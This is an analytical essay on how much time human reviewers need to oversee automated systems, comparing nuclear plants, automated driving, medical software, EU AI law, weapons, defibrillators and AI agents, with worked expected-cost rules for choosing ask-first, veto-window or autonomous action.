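At the Prairie Island nuclear plant in Minnesota, the company overestimated the time available to operators. It had found that an emergency water intake was too small, so it planned for operators to shut off some equipment that used cooling water. To give them time, it assumed that a canal would keep supplying water for an hour after an earthquake, although the canal was not built to withstand one. The NRC took enforcement action.

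### Nuclear power: time available and time required

A fire in a nuclear plant can disable the controls of a valve or pump, so somebody has to walk there and operate it by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) explains how to judge whether a plant may rely on such manual actions. The time available runs from the cue for the action to the harm that follows if nobody acts, so it is almost the same as the review window. The time required covers diagnosing the problem, fetching equipment, travelling, acting and checking that the action worked.

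An action is *feasible* if a crew can show that it fits within the time available. It is *reliable* if different crews can repeat it consistently under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds in one of three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not reliable. Much of the evidence on hospital alerts consists of median lead times, which establish only feasibility.

Operators usually finish a task faster in a demonstration than in a real emergency. In a fire, they may encounter a locked door, a stiff handwheel or smoke, and may have to wear breathing masks. In 2004 a panel of six experts estimated how much time such problems add. For a task that took 24 minutes in a demonstration, their estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. For a harder version that took 32 minutes, they ranged from 43 to 60. The panel agreed that the time available should be at least twice the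 demonstrated time.

The NRC planned to put a safety margin into a regulation but abandoned the rule, so the factor of 2 appears in the guidance only as an illustration. The nurse in the ward example would not meet that factor, because she had 78 minutes for a 58-minute response, or 1.3 times the time she needed.

The panel also warned against demonstrations held under unusually favorable conditions. A plant should not choose its most recently trained crew and let it prepare, and the operators should start as far away as they reasonably might be. The NRC guidance also protects the operators' time by requiring that whoever performs the action not serve on the fire brigade during the same fire. Few hospitals besides Kaiser's similarly protect the time of the nurses who answer alerts.

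When the time is too short, the plant can shorten the task, for example by storing tools where operators will need them or by splitting the work among more people. It can also recalculate the time available if the first estimate was too pessimistic. If neither is enough, the plant needs protection that doesn't depend on the operator, such as fire barriers with automatic detection and suppression.

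### Nuclear power: from time to the chance of error

A crew with barely enough time is more likely to make a mistake than one with plenty. SPAR-H, a method that the NRC uses in its risk models, expresses this in numbers. An analyst starts from a standard chance of failure, 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action, and multiplies it by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training and available time. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, give the time multipliers for diagnosis:

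| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Inadequate: too little, whatever the operators do | Failure is certain |
| Barely adequate: two thirds of the average time needed | 10 |
| Nominal: enough on average | 1 |
| Extra: one to two times the nominal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 |
| Expansive: more than twice the nominal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 |

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) recommends setting aside enough time for the action first and counting the rest as time for diagnosis. Suppose the action needs 10 minutes, including a small margin, an average crew needs 30 minutes for the diagnosis, and all other conditions are normal.

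| Total time available | Left for diagnosis | Chance of a failed diagnosis | Chance of failure, including the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 20 min | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 40 min | 30 min | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 60 min | 50 min | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 80 min | 70 min | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

Increasing the time available from 30 to 40 minutes prevents 9 failures in every 100 attempts. Increasing it from 60 to 80 minutes prevents only about 1 failure in every 1,000 attempts, because by then most of the remaining risk comes from the action itself.

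The multipliers are rough. Laumann and Rasmussen call the 0.01 multiplier for expansive time very optimistic. They suggest a multiplier of 50 when there is barely enough time, partly because an older method puts the chance of failure at one half when operators have less than ten minutes after an alarm. With that multiplier, the chance of failure in the first row would be about 0.5. Definitions also vary. Whaley and colleagues describe time as barely adequate when it equals the time required, not two thirds of the average. The stress factor also includes time pressure, so an analyst can easily count the same problem twice.

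Under one rule used in nuclear power, an analyst who has not estimated how long the diagnosis takes may not claim any benefit from extra time. This rule would be useful well outside that industry. Under it, a hospital that had never timed its reviews could not cite a long lead time as evidence of safety.

SPAR-H uses a single figure for the time required, although that time varies between crews. The NRC has since funded research on estimating 1 − F, the probability that an operator needs more time than is available.

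### Automated driving: ten seconds, then the car stops

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that steer and brake by themselves on motorways while the driver attends to something else. When the system can no longer handle the driving, it issues a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. This may start no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe fault, in which case it may start at once.

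The regulation does not explain the choice of ten seconds. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or tablet and faster when the situation was urgent. Individual drivers also varied more in conditions with longer averages, so when the mean is 6 seconds, a good number of drivers may need more than 10.

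Most of these experiments put drivers in urgent situations. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead let 26 drivers take over a simulated car at their own pace. The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest responses took 26 and 21 seconds, respectively. Ten seconds is therefore enough for most drivers but not all.

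Takeover time also measures when a driver touches the controls, which can be well before the driver understands the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes for 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct them. Their memory of the other cars' positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Someone who takes the wheel after three seconds may have met the system's requirement without being ready to change lanes.

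The regulation allows for slow drivers by requiring the car to stop if they do not take over in time. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer by itself rather than wait for the driver. When the system can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must prompt the driver early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

This default becomes harder to provide at higher speeds. The first version of the regulation limited the system to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. It needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre. A car stopped in a motorway lane is safer than one that nobody is controlling, but it is still a hazard to the traffic behind.

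### Medical software: when a clinician can't check the reasons

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The third is that the software supports a clinician's decision or makes recommendations. The fourth is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it.

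In guidance issued in September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the third condition as excluding software for time-critical decisions. It reasoned that people who must act urgently cannot adequately consider other information and are more prone to automation bias. One of its examples of a regulated device was software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician.

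The revised guidance of January 2026 keeps time-critical software outside the exemption but treats urgency as part of the fourth condition, because a clinician who must decide at once has no time to review the basis for the recommendation. This is a better reason, since a sepsis alert may only support a decision, as the third condition requires, and still arrive too late for anyone to check it. The revision also relaxed the FDA's separate 2022 position that software should offer a list of options instead of one specific answer. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements merely because software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

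Neither version specifies how many minutes make a decision time-critical. The test depends on the software's intended use, not on measured warning times. Those times can differ by hours for the same product, as the Epic model's did between hospitals.

When software fails the test, its maker generally needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it and has to show that it is safe and effective. The clinician gets no extra time, but someone has examined the software before it reaches the ward, which partly makes up for the check the clinician cannot do at the bedside.

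### European law: oversight without a minimum time

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

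The article sets no minimum review time, but it does set a minimum number of reviewers when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A court could decide that these people must also have enough time, because oversight has to be effective and Article 26 obliges the organisation that uses the system to give its overseers the necessary support. A careless reading of the rule, however, could allow each person to spend only a second on the match.

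Courts will not have to decide this question soon, because the EU agreed amendments this year that postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more explicit advice on time. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that organisations give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time for review". The amount depends on the judgement involved. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence. The document gives no minimum time and says that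 it does not interpret the law.

Its examples show why advice to individual reviewers is not enough. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three groups, but many had excessive workloads, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many notices went out without a proper check. Both schemes would have formally satisfied a rule that required a human reviewer.

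The EDPS also suggests that when reviewers lean heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and apply safeguards as if the system were acting alone. The same presumption would be sensible when review times are short. An employer whose staff have ten seconds per job application, for example, could then no longer describe the software as merely advisory.

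### Weapons: a proposal for five seconds

US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but sets no minimum time for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy organisation in Washington, wants Congress to set one. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover non-time-critical decisions to attack people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets or shells would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule for operational reasons.

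The number is a compromise between two lines of research. Viteznik cites studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and the gains from extra time levelled off after about seven seconds. The upper limit comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat, where position updates delayed by about ten seconds made identification markedly worse.

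Neither line of evidence supports five seconds very well. Viteznik's own account of situational awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, people needed at least 7 seconds to take in where the cars were and more than 20 to judge their relative speeds, which projection depends on. Drivers also know what a road looks like, while an officer may have to judge an unfamiliar radar track. The combat research concerned information ten seconds out of date, which isn't a problem for an officer who thinks for ten seconds while the display keeps updating.

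Supporters of faster weapons object that China or Russia could field systems without a delay and shoot first. ARI concedes that a minimum delay would then be a disadvantage, but replies that American systems already work with delays from slow data links, and that fast air defences such as Aegis and Patriot still leave supervisors a few seconds. However, the new minimum would add to existing delays. The exemptions and waivers are a better answer to the objection, though they also let commanders drop the minimum when officers are under the most pressure.

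Critics on the other side can object that five seconds would make a token check look legitimate. An officer could read about 20 words in that time. The reported Israeli checks of about 20 seconds per target were four times as long and still covered very little. The proposal also has no rule for what happens if nobody responds within five seconds, and no limit on how many recommendations one officer may have on screen at once. If ten arrive together, all their five-second periods could run out before the officer has read the second recommendation.

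The proposal's exemption for incoming missiles also creates a difficulty, because it depends on the machine's own classification, which can be wrong. In the proposal's main historical example, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003, killing both crew members. ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds and says that five seconds would not have solved the problem but could make a solution possible. However, a British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, so the proposed minimum would not have applied.

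## How to choose an autonomy level from the time available

If operators would have too little time to act, a nuclear reactor has to act by itself, whereas a self-driving car has to stop if its driver doesn't respond. Either can be the right default, depending on the time available, how often the machine's alerts are real, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

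Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or an automatic system should detect failures. The analyst estimates how often each one misses a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm. The analyst also needs to know how common failures are, how much benefit right decisions bring, and how much harm wrong ones do. The task goes to whichever has the better expected value.

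In an invented example, a failure occurs on 1% of occasions. A person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other occasions. A machine misses 2% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other occasions. If a miss is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the person's expected harm per occasion is 0.01 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.03, and the machine's is 0.05, so the person is the better choice. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the person's expected harm is 0.21 and the machine's is 0.07, so the machine is the better choice.

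Limited time affects this comparison by raising the person's miss rate, because a failure spotted too late is in effect missed. If only half of the person's checks finish in time, the miss rate rises from 20% to 60%. Even if a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the person's expected loss is then 0.07, which is higher than the machine's.

Inagaki studied a decision that a pilot must make within seconds. When an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must either stop or continue the take-off. The standard rule is to stop below V1, the take-off decision speed, and from V1 upwards to take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and pull back the throttles. In the original 2000 paper, Inagaki notes that every year some crews wrongly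 abort a take-off and run off the end of the runway.

The model allows for false alerts from the sensor and for mistakes by the pilot. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure, so the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority at speeds far below V1. The computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

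At low speed, a mistaken stop usually causes little more than a delay. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers 77 metres of runway each second the pilot hesitates, and a late attempt to stop can be worse than either a prompt stop or a take-off on the remaining engines. The computer has an advantage near V1 because the window is short, the pilot hesitates and delay is dangerous. The short window would not be a reason to take the decision away from a pilot who would decide promptly and correctly.

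Inagaki also looked for a way to leave the pilot in charge. The message "engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. A display that shows "Go" or "Abort" removes that step. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between the person and the computer.

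### A rule for unanswered alerts

Most of the hospital systems use a machine and a person in sequence: the machine raises an alert and the person checks it. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare different modes of automation, and the same reasoning leads to a rule for choosing between ask-first, a veto window and acting alone. It needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an alert is real.
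- *M* is the cost of a missed case.
- *A* is the cost of acting wrongly.
- *F* is the chance that the review finishes in time, which the queue formula can estimate.
- *E* is the expected loss after a completed review, which is above zero because reviewers make mistakes.

Correct decisions cost nothing. If a review finishes too late, an ask-first system does nothing, which is a mistake when the alert was real. A veto window leads to action, which is a mistake when the alert was false. The expected costs per alert are therefore:

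| Arrangement | Expected cost per alert |
|---|---|
| Ask-first | F·E + (1 − F)·p·M |
| Veto window | F·E + (1 − F)·(1 − p)·A |
| Acting alone | (1 − p)·A |
| Never acting | p·M |

Suppose that p is 0.13, the PPV of the Epic sepsis model at Michigan. Let a missed case cost 10 and a wrong action 1. These costs are illustrative, and no hospital has measured them. Suppose also that the reviewer accepts 90% of real alerts and 20% of false ones. The expected loss after a completed review is then

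E = 0.13 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.87 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.304.

| Arrangement | 95% of reviews finish in time | 30% of reviews finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Veto window | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Acting alone | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Never acting | 1.30 | 1.30 |

When nearly all reviews finish in time, ask-first and a veto window perform almost equally well, because the default seldom applies. When fewer than 43% finish in time (F < 0.43), ask-first does more harm in this example than a machine that acts alone, and a veto window does better than either.

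Now suppose the action is harmful and hard to undo, so a wrong one causes a loss of 20. With the same reviewer, E rises to 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.61.

| Arrangement | Same reviewer, F = 0.95 | Same reviewer, F = 0.3 | Stricter reviewer, F = 0.95 | Stricter reviewer, F = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-first | 3.49 | 1.99 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Veto window | 4.30 | 13.26 | 1.69 | 12.44 |
| Acting alone | 17.40 | 17.40 | 17.40 | 17.40 |
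| Never acting | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Doing nothing is now by far the better default. In the first two columns, ask-first has a lower expected loss when fewer reviews finish, because a reviewer who approves one false alert in five is too lenient for an action this harmful. Each completed review adds to the expected loss, and never acting beats the other three options. The last two columns assume a stricter reviewer, who approves 60% of real alerts and 2% of false ones. With this reviewer, E is 0.87 and ask-first becomes the best choice. Anyone choosing an autonomy level for a dangerous action should therefore first check that the reviewers' standard of proof suits it.

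Subtracting the cost of a veto window from the cost of ask-first gives

(1 − F) × (p·M − (1 − p)·A).

F changes the size of this difference but never its sign, so the better default depends only on the second bracket. Acting is better when p is greater than A/(A + M). This threshold is 1/11, or 9%, in the first example, where p is above it, and 20/30, or 67%, in the second, where p is far below it. A short window makes review less valuable because fewer reviews finish, but it is not by itself a reason to let a machine act. Someone who argues that a machine must act because people are too slow still has to show that p is above the threshold.

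By the same algebra, a veto window has a lower expected loss than acting alone whenever a completed review lowers that loss, however few reviews finish. A machine should therefore act with no veto only if review uses resources or waiting does harm, and the formulas above leave out both.

### Where the rule can mislead

A hospital may not know its p. The 13% figure from Michigan was calculated per patient. When Wong and colleagues instead counted individual predictions and looked for sepsis within the next four hours, p was about 1.4%, which would make doing nothing the better default. Before using the rule, a hospital has to decide what counts as one alert and which later events make an alert real.

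M is just as easy to get wrong. It should count only the harm that a response to this alert would have prevented, so a hospital that enters the full harm of untreated sepsis will give its software too much autonomy. Ward staff notice many septic patients without software. If they would soon have noticed three quarters of the cases, M falls from 10 to 2.5, p·M falls to 0.33, and doing nothing again becomes the better default.

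The rule also needs the reviewer's error rate on the alerts that the machine really produces. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* shows why an average from other cases can mislead. Let b be the machine's error rate on a given case and t the checker's miss rate on it. The share of all cases in which an error gets past both is

mean(b) × mean(t) + Cov(b, t).

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both the machine and the checker. Suppose half of the cases are easy, with a machine error rate of 2% and a checker who misses 10% of those errors. The other half are hard, with rates of 18% and 50%. The averages are 10% and 30%, so if failures were independent, 3% of cases would get through with an error, but the true figure is 4.6%. In the sepsis example, a reviewer who accepts 20% of planted false alerts might accept 50% of the model's own false alerts. E would then be 0.57 instead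 of 0.30. A veto window with F at 0.95 would give a loss of 0.58, which is still better than acting alone, but by a much smaller margin.

A related mistake is to tune the machine before considering the reviewer. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods model the machine and the person as two observers whose errors are partly correlated. They show that the alarm threshold designers usually choose, which gives the best balance of detections and false alarms from the machine alone, does not give the best performance from the pair. The threshold affects both p and the number of alerts, and it also affects F through the queue. The sensible way to choose it is to calculate the total cost at several thresholds.

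Review also takes staff time. Suppose the time for each review counts as a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the loss from a wrong action. In the first example, when F is 0.95, a veto window reduces the loss per alert by 0.54 compared with the AI acting alone, well above the 0.2 for review. When F is 0.3, the reduction is only 0.17, so the review isn't worthwhile. Late reviews are the most wasteful, because they take as much time as the others and also delay the next patient's review.

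Hurrying can raise F, but it also changes E. Suppose reviewers halve the time they spend on each alert. F rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but they accept half of all false alerts. The loss under a veto window falls only from 0.70 to 0.69. Under ask-first it falls from 1.00 to 0.86, because hurried reviewers reach more of the real cases. Managers who measure only how many reviews finish in time would see F double under both policies.

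Even a prompt and careful human decision can be worse than the machine's if other people are relying on the machine. Airliners' collision avoidance systems coordinate their advice so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes the collision over southern Germany in July 2002. One crew descended as its system advised, but the other also descended, although its system had advised a climb. The freedom to override the system was meant to protect against bad advice, but here the override removed the coordination that would have kept the aircraft apart.

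### What acting alone demands

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) has to act without human review. Surgeons place it under the skin, where it monitors the heartbeat and can give an electric shock. Ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, makes a person unconscious within seconds and kills within minutes, so neither a doctor nor the patient could review a shock in time.

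An implantable defibrillator starts treatment when the heart beats faster than a set rate for a set time, as *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains. Doctors used to choose low rates and short times because they believed that only rapid treatment could prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. They accepted that these settings would cause more unnecessary shocks.

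Unnecessary shocks are painful and frightening, and they can disturb the heart's rhythm. In an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, fast rhythms from the upper chambers of the heart caused more than 80% of inappropriate shocks. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that these shocks doubled the risk of death. The analysis can't establish that the shocks caused the deaths, because patients with such rhythms may also have had sicker hearts.

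The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested slower and more selective treatment by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three groups. One group had conventional settings. In the high-rate group, the device did not treat rhythms below 200 beats a minute and waited 2.5 seconds before treating faster ones. In the delayed group, it waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute and 12 seconds at 200 to 249.

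Both new settings greatly reduced inappropriate treatment. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reports that deaths from any cause were also 55% lower in the high-rate group (hazard ratio 0.45, p = 0.01). Deaths fell in the delayed group too, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore strong evidence that longer waits prevent unnecessary treatment, but its best evidence on survival comes from the higher threshold.

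Even the survival result needs some caution. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*, the trial's researchers suggested that hearts in the new groups may have suffered less damage from inappropriate shocks, but noted that few patients died. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results hypothesis-generating. It also notes that appropriate treatments fell without any increase in bad outcomes, which suggests that many of the slower dangerous-looking rhythms stop by themselves.

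Later work supports the safety of waiting. In the ADVANCE III trial, the device began treatment after 30 of 40 heartbeats were too fast, instead of 18 of 24. At 200 beats a minute, that means waiting at least 9 seconds instead of about 5. Treatments fell by 37%, and patients did not faint more often.

The rule explains both changes. A higher rate limits automatic action to rhythms for which M is very large, and a longer wait raises p. Suppose that 100 fast rhythms include 20 that need a shock and 80 that will stop by themselves. If the device waits until 60 of the 80 have stopped, p rises from 20% to 50%. The wait does little harm as long as the device can still successfully treat the 20 that need a shock. Like a good reviewer, a machine that acts alone should use as much of the window as it safely can.

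ICDs meet several criteria for acting alone that few other machines meet. They watch for a few well-studied conditions in one patient, and nobody could respond faster. Doctors choose the limits for each device in advance, and trials with thousands of patients have compared different limits by how many people fainted or died. Doctors learned only from those trials that settings they had considered cautious were doing unnecessary harm. A company that wants its software to act alone after a few weeks of testing has much weaker grounds for confidence.

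The wearable version of the device gives the patient time to veto a shock. It warns the patient first, and a patient who is still conscious can press buttons to stop the shock. If the patient does nothing, the device gives it. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry of 781 patients, in which the device gave appropriate shocks for 13 episodes. Another 22 patients pressed the buttons to stop 47 impending shocks. Of these episodes, 24 were sustained fast rhythms from the heart's lower chambers, which can be dangerous, but the patients were well enough to stop the shock.

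This default works because a patient who doesn't respond may be unconscious, whereas one who can press a button still has blood reaching the brain. Suppose that 13% of warnings are real emergencies, that 80% of patients in a real emergency can't respond, and that 5% of patients with false alarms don't respond for some other reason. Then 71% of unanswered warnings are real emergencies, which is above even the 67% threshold for an action that does 20 units of harm when it is wrong.

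On a hospital ward, an unanswered alert usually means that a nurse is busy, so it is weak evidence about the patient's condition. The designer of a veto window therefore needs to know p among unanswered alerts, not among all alerts. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes asking patients with implanted devices to confirm treatment through a phone app. The idea is attractive, but a patient's silence would be weaker evidence of their condition if the phone might be in another room.

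### Ways to change the terms

When every option is expensive, an organisation can try to improve p, F, E or A before it settles on an autonomy level.

**Earlier alerts** lengthen the window but usually lower accuracy. Suppose a hospital moves its sepsis alerts earlier, so that F rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and p falls from 0.13 to 0.06. Ask-first now has the lowest cost, because p has dropped below the 9% threshold. That cost is 0.32 per alert, compared with 0.70 for the old veto window. But the hospital needs more than twice as many alerts to find the same patients, so the cost per real case falls only from 5.4 to 5.3. The extra alerts would probably also lower F again.

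An aircraft's enhanced ground proximity warning system alerts the crew in two stages. It gives a caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision with the ground and a warning 20 to 30 seconds before. The caution gives the crew time to check the danger, and the warning requires them to act. A hospital could likewise put a patient on a watch list early and interrupt a nurse only when the risk becomes more certain.

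**Fewer alerts** help most if the hospital removes false ones. In the earlier queue example, cutting alerts from 5 an hour to 3 raised F from 39% to 78%. With the costs used here and an ask-first system, 5 alerts an hour produce an expected loss of 4.6 an hour. Removing two false alerts an hour halves that loss to 2.3, but removing two at random lowers it only to 4.2, because the hospital then never sees some of the real cases.

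**Reversible holding actions** give reviewers more time without settling the question. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for an hour, and hospital staff can take blood samples and prepare an antibiotic while the patient waits for a doctor. Suppose a holding action carries a loss of 0.2 and lets 90% of the late reviews finish. With F at 0.3, the expected loss in the first example is 0.48, compared with 0.70 for a veto window and 1.00 for ask-first. The holding action is worth using as long as its loss is below about 0.5, half the loss from a wrong final action.

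*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives five criteria for how much autonomy to allow: reversibility, consequence, time-criticality, how easily someone can verify the result, and exposure to attackers. Attackers matter here because anyone who can trigger a holding action at will can use it to stop legitimate work.

Designers should also measure how much harm a holding action does instead of assuming that it does little. Many ICDs first deliver a short burst of rapid pacing, which is much gentler than a shock. In one trial, this ended about three quarters of fast rhythms between 188 and 250 beats a minute. But the American College of Cardiology thinks the MADIT-RIT results suggest that the pacing may also do some harm, and asks whether every patient needs it.

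**Limits approved in advance** let people do the review when they aren't in a hurry. A cardiologist who programs an implanted defibrillator reviews a class of future decisions at once. Manheim and Homewood point out that such limits can be harder to get right than having a person approve each output, but may be the only workable choice when a system is too fast for human review or the review is too expensive.

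The best candidates for automation that acts without asking are actions that would almost never be wrong. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The pilots applied full thrust as soon as the ground warning sounded, but the speed brakes they had extended earlier were still out. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract them could have prevented the crash, because it is hard to imagine why a pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together. For an action like this, A is close to zero and p is close to 1, so asking the pilot would only waste time.

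Limits can also go out of date. After trials showed that ICDs should wait longer, doctors could program new devices to do so, but far more patients already had devices with older settings. An approval should therefore have an expiry date, and someone should be responsible for revising it when new evidence appears.

**Changing the level with the workload** is another option, because F can be 0.9 on a quiet afternoon and 0.3 at night. The Aegis air defence system has one mode in which the operator must press the fire button and another, for attacks that leave no time to react, in which the ship defends itself automatically. But asking an overloaded person to switch modes may not work. Inagaki cites an experiment in which tired participants were less likely to turn on the automation when they should have. The engineer William Rouse argued that someone with enough spare capacity to instruct and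 monitor an aid could probably do the task without it.

Automatic switching has its own problems. Participants in another experiment performed worse when control passed between them and the machine too often. If a hospital changed its default every time the queue grew by one alert, nurses would be unsure what happens when they don't respond. It would be better to change the default at fixed times, such as the start of the night shift, or after F has stayed low for an hour. People also have to accept the change. In a study of automation that can take authority when time is short, Inagaki and Moray (1999) found that participants trusted it more when it was reliable.

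The autonomy level that saves the most time may not reduce workload the most. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated one step in the emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator tube at a nuclear plant. The sequence of tasks finished soonest on average with a veto window, but the operators' mental load was lowest when the system acted first and then informed them. If the same reviewers handle many systems, the lighter load may matter more than the saved time, because it raises F for everything else in their queue.

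### Delay and empty consent

Supporters of automation can object that people die while a machine waits for permission. In the first example, this objection holds against ask-first when fewer than 43% of reviews finish in time, because ask-first is then worse than no review at all. The objection is weaker against a veto window. With F at 0.3, acting at once would be better only if waiting caused an average loss of more than 1.3 per real case, which is 13% of the loss from missing the case entirely. With F at 0.95, the threshold rises to 41%.

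A delay of a few minutes does far more harm in ventricular fibrillation than a delay of half an hour probably does to a stable patient who might have sepsis. Doctors who programmed early implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) believed that seconds mattered for every fast rhythm, and they were wrong about many of them. Anyone who argues that urgency justifies more AI autonomy should have data on how outcomes change with delay for that kind of case.

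Critics of automation object that a veto window treats silence as consent. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision can make an essentially automated process look as if humans oversee it. We can use the rule to calculate how much the reviewer helps. Compared with acting alone, a veto window reduces expected loss by F × ((1 − p)·A − E). If only 5% of reviews finish in time, expected loss in the first example falls from 0.87 to 0.84, a reduction of about 3%. If every review finishes but the reviewer approves all real alerts and 95% of false ones, the reduction is 5%.

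An organisation that runs a veto window like this should describe the system as automatic and meet the standard of evidence for machines that act alone. It also shouldn't blame reviewers for errors they had almost no chance to stop. To claim more human control than that, it needs records of how many reviews finished before the action took effect, and tests with known errors to show how often reviewers vetoed them.

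Some veto windows would pass this test. The patients who stopped 47 shocks were each watching one machine, knew directly how they felt, and had a strong reason to press the button. A reviewer who watches twenty systems and sees only a summary of each has none of these advantages, even if the procedure allows the same number of seconds.

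## Reviewing AI agents that work faster than people

An AI *agent* is a system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Some software developers now run several agents at once, so their situation is closer to that of the reviewer with twenty systems than that of the patient with one. If the agents ask permission before each step, the developer, like a nurse, gets many requests that are nearly all harmless and only occasionally one that matters.

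Unlike a septic patient, who keeps getting worse while an alert waits for a nurse, an agent that has asked for permission does nothing until somebody answers. The time available for review then depends mostly on how long the organisation is willing to leave the agent idle.

### Pausing to lengthen the window

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) treats pauses as part of an application's structure. At human checkpoints, the software stops until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. In the time condition, such a pause increases W without changing R. If an agent must ask before it deletes a customer database, the window for preventing the deletion can last all weekend.

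Pausing an agent for review helps only if the pause comes before the harm. Nobody can recall an email after the agent has sent it, and stopping an agent halfway through moving records between two databases could leave both incomplete. Some tasks also have deadlines that reviewers can't control. An intruder, for example, won't wait while the agent defending a network is paused for review.

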